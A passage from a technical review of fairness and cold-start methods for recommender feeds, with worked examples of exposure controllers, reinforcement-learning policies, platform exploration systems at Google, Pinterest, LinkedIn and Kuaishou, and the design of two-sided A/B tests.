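Adjusted score = predicted watch time + gain × shortfall

The shortfall is the producer's target share of impressions minus their share so far, or zero if they have reached the target. The gain sets how strongly the feed reacts to the shortfall.

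Suppose each of the four creators should get at least 10% of impressions. After 80 viewers, A has 60 impressions, B and D have eight each, and C has four. C's share is 5%, which is 5 percentage points below the minimum, so its shortfall is 0.05. The others have none. Multiplying the shortfall by a gain of 100 adds 5 seconds to C's score, and a gain of 500 adds 25.

| Viewer | A | C, no bonus | C, gain 100 | C, gain 500 |
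|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 30 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Cooking | 20 | 18 | 23 | 43 |

With a gain of 100, C overtakes A for cooking viewers only, and each impression loses 2 seconds of watch time. With a gain of 500, the feed also shows C to comedy viewers, who would watch for 10 seconds instead of 30.

However, exposure may never reach the target if the gain is low. C needs a bonus of 2 seconds to overtake A with cooking viewers, and a gain of 100 provides that only while C's share is below 8%, so C settles at about 8%. D needs 14 seconds, but even with no impressions its bonus cannot exceed 0.10 × 100 = 10 seconds, so its share falls towards zero.

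Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, avoid this problem by using the accumulated shortfall, which grows while a producer is getting less exposure than its target. C is 80 × 0.05 = 4 impressions behind, so a gain of 1.25 seconds per missing impression gives C the same 5-second bonus as before. D's bonus reaches 14 seconds once D is about 11 impressions behind. D then stays about 11 behind, which is a shrinking fraction of all impressions, so its share is 8.9% after 1,000 viewers and 9.9% after 10,000.

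FairCo, a controller developed by Morik and colleagues, compares groups' exposure relative to their merit and raises the scores of groups that are behind. It also learns from users' clicks how relevant items are. Morik and colleagues proved that the disparity between groups shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rankings if the groups' merits stay fixed. In tests with simulated news readers and MovieLens film ratings, FairCo lost only a little ranking quality. The proof does not cover short-video platforms, where merits change because videos lose their appeal within weeks.

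FairCo began as a practical rule, and later work connected it with the linear program. De Pasquale and colleagues set out the derivation. The platform starts with a multiplier of zero for each producer and ranks items by predicted watch time plus the multiplier. After each viewer, it changes the multiplier by

gain × (target exposure per viewer − exposure just delivered)

and never lets it fall below zero. As long as the multiplier stays positive, these changes add up to the gain times the accumulated shortfall, which is FairCo's bonus. The bonuses in the four-creator feed therefore move towards 2 seconds for C, 6 for B and 14 for D, the multipliers that solve the linear program, although the platform never solves it.

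### Delay and overshoot

A controller can overshoot if its data arrive late. Suppose the platform updates its impression counts only after every 20 viewers, of whom 12 like comedy and eight like cooking. With a gain of 500 on the average shortfall, all 20 see C, who then has 24 of 100 impressions. The platform loses 20 seconds of watch time for each comedy viewer and two for each cooking viewer, or 256 seconds in total. C then gets no impressions until their share falls below 10%, which takes more than 140 further viewers. With a gain of 100, only the eight cooking viewers see C, who ends up with 12 of 100 impressions, and the loss is 16 seconds.

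The high gain would do much less harm if updates were immediate. A single impression would cut C's bonus from 25 seconds to 19, and a 19-second bonus is too small for C to displace A for the next comedy viewer. A platform with slow data therefore needs a lower gain, which means producers will wait longer for a correction.

Accumulated shortfalls can also give a creator too much exposure after a break. If D posts nothing while 1,000 viewers use the feed, D falls a further 100 impressions behind. At 1.25 seconds per missing impression, that adds 125 seconds to the score of D's next video, and the feed shows the video to almost everyone until D has made up most of the shortfall. A platform can prevent this by limiting the bonus or by not counting periods when a creator has nothing to show.

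### Choosing the time window

A longer window gives the platform more freedom to choose suitable viewers. Suppose 100 comedy viewers arrive on Friday and 100 cooking viewers on Saturday, and C's target is 10%. If the platform must meet the target each day, it shows C to ten comedy viewers and ten cooking viewers and loses 10 × 20 + 10 × 2 = 220 seconds. If it only has to meet the target over the two days, it can show C to 20 cooking viewers on Saturday and lose 40 seconds.

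Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, designed controllers for targets that run over days, weeks or months. A music service might aim to give local artists half of all exposure over a month, for example. Their controllers try to maximise

total usefulness to users − Σ φᵢ × max(0, target *i* − exposure *i* at the end)

where φᵢ is the penalty for each unit by which the feed misses target *i*. The first controller meets the targets but gives up a lot of engagement. The second balances the two aims, works best when the mix of users is steady, and is closely related to FairCo. The third plans ahead, using predictable patterns in who will arrive.

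In the Friday and Saturday example, the second controller measures C against steady progress, so it treats C as behind on Friday and, if the gain is high enough, shows C to comedy viewers. The third controller plans ahead and can wait for Saturday, but it will miss the target if the cooking viewers don't come. Brantley and colleagues found that all three controllers performed well on synthetic and real data, but differed in efficiency, robustness and ability to plan.

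The time window for meeting an exposure target should be no longer than producers can wait. A monthly target for each video makes little sense if most videos peak in their first week. A monthly target for each creator is more reasonable, because the platform can meet it with whichever of the creator's videos is current, but a month is still too long for a creator who would quit after two bad weeks.

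### Learning a policy by trial and error

Controllers of this kind react to a shortfall but take no account of how today's recommendations change users and creators. *Reinforcement learning* tries to include these effects. The system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an *action* in each *state*, by trying actions and receiving *rewards*. In a feed, the state is usually a summary of the user's recent activity, the action is the next item to show, and the reward might be engagement plus a bonus for showing a little-seen item. The system tries to maximise

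*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, suppose showing C instead of A reduces watch time by 2 seconds now but increases it by 3 seconds on each of the next two visits. If γ is 0.9, the total effect is −2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.13 seconds. A system that optimized only for the next video would show A instead.

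Some methods use a high-level policy to set a fairness goal for the next few steps and a low-level policy to pick items that serve both that goal and the user. This divides a hard problem into two easier ones, because fairness depends on many recommendations while engagement changes with each one.

Brantley and colleagues prefer explicit targets. They argue that end-to-end reinforcement learning hides important decisions, is hard to reproduce, and can lead to reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) or to manipulation of users. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed.

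### Three systems and their results

Lu and colleagues built a two-level system, LHRL, around the life cycle of a video. One model predicts whether each video is in its growth, mature or decline phase. The high-level policy sets weights for popular and long-tail videos (the top 20% by exposure and the rest) and for the three phases. The low-level policy then scores each video as

interest × popularity weight × (1 + phase weight)

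Suppose a growing long-tail video has an interest score of 0.5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.3, while a declining popular video has an interest score of 0.7 and weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The first scores 0.39 and the second 0.31, so the long-tail video is more likely to appear even though the user is less interested in it.

LHRL was compared with 11 other reinforcement-learning methods in simulators based on two Kuaishou datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand. In sessions of up to 20 videos, LHRL earned an average total reward of 15.6 on KuaiRec, compared with 13.8 for the best rival, and 12.7 on KuaiRand, compared with 11.1. The evidence for greater fairness is weaker. On a measure of unequal treatment where lower is fairer, LHRL scored 0.009 on KuaiRec, compared with 0.010 for the best rival, and 0.184 on KuaiRand, compared with 0.220. The KuaiRand scores varied so much between the five runs, with standard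 deviations of 0.27 and 0.30, that the difference could easily be chance.

The phase information helped. Without it, LHRL's reward on KuaiRec was 13.2 and its unfairness score rose to 0.037. But new videos gained less than one might expect. As training went on, LHRL showed more mature videos and fewer declining ones, while exposure for growing videos stayed low and steady. A policy like this may do little for a creator who has just posted a first video.

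Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, try to shift users' preferences gradually towards long-tail items, because they argue that inserting such items abruptly puts users off. Their system, HRL4PFG, represents users and items as vectors in the same space. A high-level policy chooses a target point in this space and keeps it for a few steps, earning reward for engagement and for recommending items that few users have liked. A low-level policy picks from items near the target, earning reward for engagement and for bringing the system's estimate of the user's preferences closer to the target.

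The experiments compared HRL4PFG with seven other methods in simulators that also used KuaiRec and KuaiRand. In sessions of up to 30 videos, its total reward was 30.0 on KuaiRec, against 17.4 for the next best method, and 10.0 on KuaiRand, against 6.2. Exposure was more equal than under any other method but still extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.982 on KuaiRec, against 0.990 for the next most equal method, and 0.955 on KuaiRand, against 0.981. Increasing the reward for moving preferences beyond a modest level worsened both engagement and fairness.

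Guo and colleagues used a single policy, FairAgent, to help new items. The state contains the user's vector and the items they interacted with most recently, and each action adds one item to a list of 20. The reward has three parts. The first rewards items the user responds to. The second compares the balance of new and old items in the list with the balance in that user's history, so users who rarely try new items are shown fewer of them. The third gives 0.1 for showing a new item and 1 if the user responds to it, which encourages the policy to find new items that people like.

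They tested FairAgent on two versions of KuaiRec and on Steam, adding it to three existing recommenders and comparing it with three other fairness methods. On KuaiRec, FairAgent raised the share of new items to between 27% and 34%, while none of the other methods raised it much above zero. On Steam, the share reached 13% to 16% with FairAgent. The table shows the hit rate before and after adding FairAgent, which is how often the list of 20 contained something the user chose.

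| Existing recommender | KuaiRec (small), before | After | Steam, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| LightGCN | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ALDI (uses item content) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Accuracy rose sharply on KuaiRec, where users quickly moved on to new videos that the old recommenders missed. It fell on Steam, where most people preferred older games. Whether giving new items more exposure reduces engagement therefore depends on how much the existing recommender underestimates demand for them.

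All three systems concern items rather than creators. An established creator's latest video counts as new, and one of their less successful videos may count as long-tail, so a platform could improve all these measures without giving small creators a larger audience.

### Does steering tastes manipulate users?

A serious objection to changing people's tastes to meet a producer quota is that it serves producers rather than the person whose tastes are changed. The platform chooses a sequence of videos to make that person want something else, and it need not tell them.

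A defender could reply that every feed shapes tastes, including one full of popular videos, and that users may be glad to be introduced gradually to a niche creator. In HRL4PFG, however, changing tastes is a goal rather than a side effect. Its low-level policy earns reward when a user's estimated preferences move towards the target, whether or not the user benefits. Asking users afterwards whether they are satisfied cannot fully answer the objection, because they will judge by their new tastes.

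Steering is easier to defend when users choose the goal themselves. Brantley and colleagues give the example of a shopper who asks a website to help make 30% of next month's purchases local. A platform that is only trying to meet a producer quota should first look for people who already like the content. C can gain exposure without any change in viewers' tastes, because cooking viewers enjoy C's video almost as much as A's.

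It is also unclear whether HRL4PFG changes users' tastes at all. The system estimates a user's preferences from their latest interactions, so the estimate can change when the feed shows different videos, even if the user's tastes stay the same.

### When creators leave

A platform also has to choose targets that keep the right creators. De Pasquale and colleagues explore this with their example of a niche creator who quits for lack of exposure. The example has three creators and three groups of users, and each user sees one creator. The table gives each creator's value to each group.

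| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A creator with a share *e* of all exposure stays with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−100(*e* − 0.10)))

This probability is 50% at a share of exactly 10% and 88% at 12%, so a floor has to be somewhat above 10% to keep a creator reliably.

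An exposure floor of 12% guarantees Creators 2 and 3 about 25 of the 210 recommendations each. The best way to meet it still shows Creator 2 to everyone in Group 3, and also to about 15 people in Group 2. But about 25 people in the large groups must see Creator 3, who is worth nothing to them, instead of Creator 1, who is worth 0.9. Total value falls by 16%, and three quarters of the loss comes from showing Creator 3.

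The article's alternative is an *opportunity floor*, which guarantees each creator exposure in proportion to their total value across all users. This total is 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3, so a floor high enough to give Creator 2 a 12% share guarantees Creator 3 less than one recommendation.

| Rule | Recommendations for 1, 2 and 3 | Value lost now | Chance that Creator 2 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
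| Most valuable creator for each user | 200, 10, 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Exposure floor of 12% | 160, 25, 25 | 16% | 88% |
| Opportunity floor | 184, 25, 0.4 | 4.2% | 88% |

The opportunity floor is clearly better here, but even it does not increase total value. If Creator 2 leaves, Group 3 is shown Creator 1 instead, and total value falls by 3.7%, from 189 to 182. Using the floor to prevent this reduces total value by 4.2% for as long as the floor is in place. The argument for keeping Creator 2 is therefore that the ten people in Group 3 would otherwise get much worse recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues argue more generally that fairness can improve a system's overall performance over time. That could still happen if losing a niche creator also drove away users or discouraged other creators, but this example includes neither effect.

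An exposure floor can be better in other circumstances. Creator 3 might be the only one to express a particular political view, or might improve with practice and an audience. An opportunity floor would drop this creator before anyone found out whether either was true.

De Pasquale and colleagues suggest splitting the work between a controller, which adjusts rankings from minute to minute to meet the targets, and the platform, which revises the targets over months as it learns how creators respond. Brantley and colleagues point out that this makes learning easier, because estimating how the number of suppliers depends on one figure, such as small suppliers' share of exposure, is much simpler than tracing it to millions of separate rankings.

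### How far to trust simulated users

The engagement gains that Lu and Xia report depend heavily on how their simulated users behave. In the test of HRL4PFG, a user leaves after three videos in a row from the most popular 20%. In the test of LHRL, unfair recommendations can end a session early. These rules alone can lead a method that shows more long-tail videos to keep users longer and collect more reward. HRL4PFG still outperformed the other methods when Xia and colleagues let users tolerate up to six popular videos in a row, but real people do not normally close an app because its videos are popular. The tests are useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions, but they are not evidence that fairer feeds hold people's attention longer.

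The datasets used to simulate responses also differ in how many user-video pairs they cover. The KuaiRec test set has about 4.68 million records for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, or 99.6% of possible pairs, so a simulator can look up how a real user responded to almost any of the videos. KuaiRand's test set covers only about 0.6% of pairs, so a model has to predict nearly all the responses.

FairAgent's test used people's real choices of items, but they made those choices while using Kuaishou's or Steam's own recommendations. None of the three tests included creators who post more, change their work or quit. The retention example does include creators who quit, but De Pasquale and colleagues call their simulations "intentionally simple".

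The evidence that controllers can keep exposure on target is stronger. A platform can count impressions in its own logs and check within hours whether a producer is catching up to its target, without needing to know why people watch.

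## Giving new and little-known creators a first audience

A controller can deliver a set number of impressions to a new creator, but it chooses the viewers by predicted watch time, which is mostly guesswork when the creator is new. Large platforms have built separate systems for this cold-start problem, some mainly to find good material for users and others to keep creators posting.

### Reserved slots

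The simplest method is to set aside a place in the feed where new items compete only with one another. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google did this on a platform with billions of users. One slot was open only to items that were recent or had few positive interactions. A retrieval model picked 50 candidates that suited the user, and a filter removed any that had *graduated*, meaning they already had enough interactions to compete in the ordinary slots. A quick scoring step cut the rest to ten, and the platform's main ranking model chose one.

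Over a month, the number of items with more than 1,000 impressions a day rose by 7.2%. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, while viewing time for small providers, those with fewer than an undisclosed number of subscribers, rose by 5.5%. Providers also uploaded more, and the increase grew over the month. Google used a co-diverted test, which splits users and creators into matching groups so that the slot could not also help creators in the comparison group.

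Items that gain early popularity can dominate even a slot for newcomers. Google compared a retrieval model that updated within hours of users' first reactions with one that relied on items' content. The fast-updating model favoured new items that were already gaining interactions, and the time users spent viewing small providers' items fell by 1.41%. Using the content model for 80% of requests and the fast-updating model for the rest raised that viewing time by 0.45%.

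Google engineers also tested whether items on a short-video platform kept their audience after leaving reserved slots. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted only the positive interactions that items earned afterwards. Over three months, 48% more items passed 10,000 such interactions and 54% more passed 10 million, so the slots had found items that could succeed without constant help.

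To test whether users benefit from more choice, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the platform's catalogue from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further the more they hid and the longer the test ran. This supports exploration only indirectly, because hiding random items is not the reverse of adding little-known ones. The benefit of a larger catalogue may also level off.

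Facebook tested a similar idea in its video service, Facebook Watch, by giving about 6% of impressions to creators whom the user had never engaged with (Mahajan, Dharwadker and colleagues, 2023, *PIE*). The engineers separately varied whether users saw these videos and whether the recommender learned from the results. Showing the videos reduced engagement by 0.53%, and learning from the results raised it by 0.28%. With both together, engagement did not change significantly, and the number of users' strong connections with creators, defined by repeated engagement, rose by 3.5%. The creators in the test were new to the viewer, but many may have been well known to others. Facebook also excluded creators whose videos it judged to be low in quality.

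### Choosing which newcomer to show

A platform that always shows the new item with the best record so far will stop showing good items that had an unlucky start. *Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing a random score for each item from the range of values consistent with its record, then showing the item with the highest score. An item with ten impressions has a wide range, so it is sometimes shown even if its average is poor. After thousands of impressions the range is narrow, and the item is shown only if people like it.

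Google used this method for the quick scoring step in its reserved slot. Su and colleagues extended it to the whole feed by estimating the uncertainty in the main ranking model's predictions for each user and video. In a six-week test, positive interactions with videos less than three days old rose by about 2.6%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests and that people using a short-video feed like fresh material. Exploration need not reduce engagement if the platform explores where its predictions are least certain and the audience likes novelty.

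Facebook has since used Thompson sampling to retrieve videos for Reels, its short-video feed. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to videos that fewer than 10,000 users had seen. In a five-day test with about 12 million users in each group, impressions rose by 17% overall and shifted towards the least-seen videos. Likes per impression also rose most for those videos, so the system chose the extra viewers well. The test was too short to show whether creators posted more.

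### Correcting models that underrate new items

A platform needs less exploration if its models assess new items accurately. Ranking models usually rely on an item's past clicks and likes, which a new item lacks. When Google removed popularity figures and item identities from the retrieval model for its reserved slot, 3.3% more items reached 1,000 impressions a day and users spent 2.6% more time on new items.

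Pinterest, where users find and save images and products, measured the error in its main ranking model. Ebrahimi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Warmer for Less*, looked at items that users had engaged with and found that the model had scored the new ones 8% to 14% lower than the established ones. They gave information about an item's content a more direct influence on its score, and created extra training examples by blending pairs of real ones. They also added a penalty to the training objective:

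(average score of established items − average score of new items)²

Together, these changes raised engagement with fresh content by about 10% without reducing overall engagement. The penalty pushes the two averages together even if new items are not equally good, so a platform has to check that it is correcting an error rather than hiding a real difference in quality.

Scoring new videos by their content creates another problem, because creators can influence the score. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) shows that editing a cover or title can get a new video more exposure before anyone has watched it. It proposes scoring new videos from the footage alone, with any text in the frames masked. A model given only the footage also ranked new videos better than one given the covers and titles as well.

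### Pinterest's PinEqualizer

Since 2024, Pinterest has been building a system that combines most of these methods. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works across the home feed, related items and search, which together account for 92% of Pinterest's impressions.

Pinterest receives too many uploads to test them all, so the system first picks the most promising. It estimates each item's engagement rate as

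(*pN* + *e*) / (*N* + *n*)

where *p* is the rate that a model predicts from the item's content and other information, *e* is the number of engagements so far, *n* is the number of impressions, and *N* sets how much weight the prediction carries. Suppose the model predicts 4%, *N* is 100, and the item has nine engagements from 100 impressions. The estimate is (4 + 9)/200 = 6.5%. Items with the highest estimates enter an exploration pool. They leave it when they have enough engagement to graduate, or when even an optimistic estimate of their rate is low.

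Pinterest keeps a separate search index for this pool, so that retrieval always supplies some unexplored items. During training, it hides items' past engagement figures at random, which forces its models to rely more on content. It then adds a bonus to each item's ranking score:

α / √(1 + β × impressions)

Here α is the bonus for an item nobody has seen, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. Pinterest has not published either value. Suppose that in the four-creator feed α is 10 seconds, β is 0.08, viewers keep arriving, and A already has so many impressions that its bonus is negligible.

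| C's impressions so far | Bonus (seconds) | C's score with cooking viewers | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 21.3 | 20 |
| 300 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

C gets about 300 impressions, each of which loses 2 seconds of predicted watch time. If cooking viewers do watch for 18 seconds, C disappears from the feed after those impressions. If they watch for 23 seconds, the platform raises its prediction and C keeps the audience without a bonus. B, who needs a bonus of 6 seconds to overtake A with comedy viewers, gets about 23 impressions. D would need a bonus of 14 seconds and gets no impressions.

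An uncertainty bonus never grows, whereas a controller raises a creator's bonus for as long as the creator is behind target. Pinterest also uses a version of the uncertainty bonus that depends on how unfamiliar an item's features are, not only on its impressions. On the related-items page, this version raised engagement with fresh content by a further 5.8%. In search, Pinterest reduces the bonus for items that match the query poorly.

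On the related-items page, the simple version of the bonus raised engagement with under-explored items by only 3%, compared with 17% for the exploration pool and 19% for better information in the ranking model. The best place to intervene varied. At one point, retrieval on the related-items page was supplying plenty of fresh items but the ranking model was dropping them, while in search too few got through retrieval. Strongly pushing the average scores of new and old items together made search results less relevant, so Pinterest used a milder penalty there.

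Pinterest measures the value of new material to users with a *holdout*, a group of users who see nothing created after the test began. Everyone else sees new items, but Pinterest hides an equal number of randomly chosen ones from them, so both groups choose from the same number of items. In 2025, access to new items raised shopping sessions by 18.5%, more than five times the gain for other sessions in North America. The overall gain in North America was 24% larger than in 2024, and the gain elsewhere was 49% larger.

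Impressions of fresh content on Pinterest have risen by 350%. The number of successful providers, those whose share of all engagement exceeds a set threshold, rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. Pinterest strictly limited how much engagement it could lose from each change it launched, but Gudmundsson and colleagues do not report the limit.

The growth in successful providers is weaker evidence than the holdout, because it compares one year with the next and other changes at Pinterest may have contributed. It also doesn't show how many of those providers were small. Merchants upload whole catalogues at once, so a large shop can benefit from a system that favours new items too.

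### Valuing feedback to the creator

Another approach is to count a creator's benefit directly in the ranking. LinkedIn, the professional social network, had tried this by 2018. *Feedback Shaping*, by Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), gives the formula for a post's score:

*w* × value to the viewer + (1 − *w*) × chance that the viewer responds × value of a response to the creator

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the viewer's interests count. A response is worth more to a creator who gets few. LinkedIn's first version set the value of a response at e^(−expected responses), which is 1 for a creator with no expected responses, 0.37 for a creator with one, and less than 0.01 for a creator with five.

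Tu, Lo and colleagues replaced this rule with a model that predicts how much one more response raises the chance that a person will post in the following week. The predicted effect was larger for monthly visitors to LinkedIn than for daily visitors. The model learned from records of past behaviour, so some of the effect may reflect other differences between people who get many responses and people who get few.

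With the first version, 5.3% more creators kept posting, and LinkedIn set the weight so that viewers' activity did not change. The new model led to a further 4.9% increase in the number of people who received a response to something they had posted or shared publicly. Retention rose by a further 3.5%, but this could have been due to chance. With the new model, 0.3% to 0.5% more viewers liked, commented or shared.

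### Finding viewers for each upload

An ordinary recommender picks the best item for each viewer, which in the four-creator feed is always A. A recommender that instead picks the best viewers for each item would match C with cooking viewers and B with comedy viewers.

Google added a step of this kind to its exploration system for short videos. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, withhold a new video from a user if

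predicted chance that this user is satisfied < video's average satisfaction − 2 standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the average is. If 40 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied, the average is 40% and the standard deviation about 5 points, so the cut-off is about 30%. After 1,000 impressions with the same average, the cut-off rises to about 37%. A user with a 33% chance of being satisfied could see the video early on, but not later. In a live test, exploratory impressions fell by 20%, but users were more satisfied with the new videos they saw, and the stock of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Choosing viewers well can therefore help newcomers more than giving their videos more impressions.

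Kuaishou built a recommender, DualRec, that works from the creator's side by looking for 200 viewers for each uploaded video. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which runs on the company's app Kwai. Kwai has over 100 million users, and its creators upload more than 4 million videos a day.

It finds candidates by matching the video's vector with users' vectors, and by looking for people who liked similar videos. It then ranks the candidates by

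Σ (weight × predicted response) / (viewer's average response rate)

where the sum covers likes, comments, follows and other responses. Likes and comments have more weight than in Kwai's ordinary ranking and watch time has less, because creators on Kwai cannot see how long people watched.

Dividing by the viewer's average response rate favours people with a particular interest in the video. Someone who likes 10% of all videos and has a 12% chance of liking this one scores 1.2, while someone who likes only 2% and has a 6% chance scores 3. A like from the second person gives Kwai better information about whom the video suits. Adding this division, along with other changes to the scoring, raised the like rate for the videos by 0.8% and the follow rate for their creators by 1.5%.

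Recommenders that choose viewers for a creator have a problem that ordinary recommenders don't, because the chosen viewers may never open the app. Only about 30% of Kwai's users open it on a given day. When DualRec chose from all users, 49% of the 200 people it picked visited the next day. Kuaishou then trained a model to predict who would visit, using each person's activity over the previous 30 days, which raised the figure to 82%.

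Without a limit, DualRec also tended to pick the same people repeatedly, assigning more than 10,000 videos to some users and none to many others. Kuaishou therefore removes a user from the candidates once they have ten videos waiting. Viewers' attention is still scarce, because finding 200 viewers for each of 4 million uploads takes 800 million matches a day, enough to fill all ten places for 80 million visitors.

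When a chosen viewer opens the app, the matched video gets a bonus to its score but still competes with ordinary candidates, so it may not be shown. Kuaishou allocated 2% of exposures to DualRec's choices and left the rest to the ordinary recommender.

Kuaishou compared DualRec with a system that already favoured videos with few impressions. The first version raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 impressions by 11.7%, and four later improvements brought the total increase to about 26%. Since DualRec seeks only 200 viewers per video, the ordinary recommender must have found most of their audience afterwards. After 21 days, 2.9% more creators were uploading on a given day than in the comparison group, a difference that had grown gradually during the test.

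The effect on viewers is less clear. Chen, Wang and colleagues treated watch time and daily visits as constraints and report that no experiment reduced them, but they do not publish the figures. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) instead criticizes DualRec and similar systems for treating creators as passive targets. Creators cannot tell DualRec whom they hope to reach, although musicians told Dinnissen and Bauer that they wanted this kind of control.

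### The order of first appearances

Two new creators can get equal exposure but not an equal chance of gaining followers, because viewers compare each creator with those they have already seen. Jaoua and colleagues studied this in October 2025 with a simulation in which all viewers agree on which creators are better. Viewers see one creator at a time and follow a creator only if they don't already follow a better one. A creator who appears after a strong rival therefore gains fewer followers than one who appears first.

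Their remedy, *ordered pairwise comparison*, shows every pair of creators, in both orders, to equal-sized groups of viewers. With four creators there are 12 ordered pairs. With one viewer per pair, every creator appears first to three viewers and gains three followers. In the second round, the best creator gains three more followers, the second-best gains two, the third-best gains one, and the last gains none. The totals are 6, 5, 4 and 3, in order of quality, and every creator has had six impressions. The platform can then switch to any ordinary recommender.

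Jaoua and colleagues call an outcome fair to the tenth-best creator, for example, if that creator is among the ten most followed. They simulated 100 creators and 49,500 viewers. With the paired start, every creator had a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. Without it, the lowest rate for any creator was 57% when the platform recommended creators in proportion to their followers, and 58% when it chose at random. Viewers found good creators equally quickly with or without the paired start.

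The method helps less once bias has built up. In a second simulation, the platform began with part of the real rating history of 100 film-noir movies. The method's advantage disappeared at about 5% of the history, and above that, recommending by popularity gave fairer results. At 9%, the lowest-quality films had fair outcomes up to 20 percentage points less often than under recommendation by popularity. One reason is that viewers who already follow the best and third-best films will never follow the second-best, whatever the platform shows them. Another is that the groups of viewers shown each film are no longer comparable. If the second-best film goes mainly to people who already follow the best one, while the third-best goes to people who follow nothing, the third-best will gain more followers.

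A large platform could use the method only within small groups of similar newcomers. Pairing each of 4 million daily uploads with every other would produce 16 trillion ordered pairs. Each pair also needs more viewers if viewers' choices are unreliable. By Jaoua and colleagues' formula, 22 viewers per ordered pair are enough if people choose according to quality 90% of the time, but 266 are needed if they do so 70% of the time. Where tastes differ, as between comedy and cooking viewers, there is no single quality ranking to discover.

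### A chance or a share

Exploration gives creators extra impressions so that the platform can judge their work. These impressions end once the platform decides it knows enough. Most exposure standards instead give creators a share of the audience, as when an exposure floor gives D ten of every hundred impressions for as long as the floor lasts. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a common version of exploration, known in the industry as a traffic pool. The platform shows a new video to perhaps 100 people, moves it to a pool of about 500 if it does better than similar videos, and otherwise stops promoting it.

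Whether this counts as fairness depends on what the platform owes its creators. If exposure should follow merit, the platform owes nothing more to a creator whose work viewers did not like in a proper trial. But a trial is not enough if creators deserve an audience regardless of popularity, as Brown argues for political speakers. A trial also does little for a creator whose work only a few people will ever enjoy, unless it reaches those people.

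Exploration can give newcomers unequal chances. Pinterest tests the most promising items first, and its predictions can draw on a provider's earlier engagement and on sales outside Pinterest, so popular merchants start ahead. This spares viewers many poor recommendations, but a newcomer with no record and unusual work may look unpromising and never get the trial that would prove the prediction wrong. Meehan and Pauwels found a similar pattern in models that scored new items by their content, which favoured items resembling existing best-sellers.

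DualRec comes closer to an equal chance because it is designed to give every upload the same number of viewers. But it does this per upload, not per creator, so frequent posters and famous creators get a trial for every new video. A platform that wants to help small creators has to reserve some exploration for them or, like Google, check separately whether they benefit.

A trial must also include enough viewers to be accurate. Suppose 10% of viewers like the average video, and a traffic pool promotes any video that more than ten of its first 100 viewers like. A video that 12% of people would like fails about a third of the time, and one that only 8% would like passes about 18% of the time. With 500 viewers and the same 10% standard, the 12% video would fail only about 9% of the time, but the trial would use five times as many impressions. Field experiments that give small creators more exposure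 can show how much such trials reduce viewing time.

A platform that offers trials should report how many creators completed one, because a rise in total impressions for new items could come entirely from newcomers the system already predicted would succeed.

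## Testing an exposure change on viewers and creators together

A platform that gives small creators more exposure needs to know whether viewers watch less and whether the creators post more. Platforms usually test changes by randomly assigning people to a treatment group that gets the change or a control group that does not, then comparing the two groups. This is called an A/B test. The comparison is valid only if one person's result does not depend on which group other people are in. On a feed, results often do depend on other people's groups, because viewers share the same creators and creators compete for the same viewers.

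### Splitting only viewers or only creators

Suppose the platform gives half its viewers the four-creator feed with a floor of ten, while the other half see only A. Comparing the two halves shows how much the floor reduces watch time. But C is a single creator whose audience comes from both halves. If C responds by posting a second video, viewers in both halves can see it, so the comparison misses the effect. Su and colleagues call this leakage between the groups. The test also gives creators a much weaker version of the change. If only five of the hundred viewers get the new feed, C can expect half an impression instead of ten, which is unlikely to affect how often C posts.

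The platform could split the creators instead, but then the two groups compete for impressions. Suppose two halves of the creators share 100 impressions equally, and boosting one half changes the split to 60/40. The boosted half gained ten impressions, all from the control half, but comparing 60 with 40 would give an estimated increase of 50%. If the platform boosted everyone, all the scores would rise together and the ranking would stay the same, so each half would get 50 impressions again and the true effect would be zero.

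Boosting all new creators would usually have some effect, because they would take impressions from established creators, who don't get the boost. But a test that boosts only half the new creators overstates that effect, because the boosted half also takes impressions from the other half. Statisticians call this problem *interference*. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) cites marketplace research in which simple comparisons were wrong by a factor of two or more.

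In *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, Johari and Murthy (2026) studied markets where each customer books at most one listing and each listing can be booked once. They proved that when one side of the market is much scarcer than the other, randomising the scarcer side makes the bias small without a serious loss of precision. However, videos don't sell out as these listings do, and the result concerns the total number of bookings, whereas an exposure test measures how impressions are divided among creators.

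### The Weixin experiment

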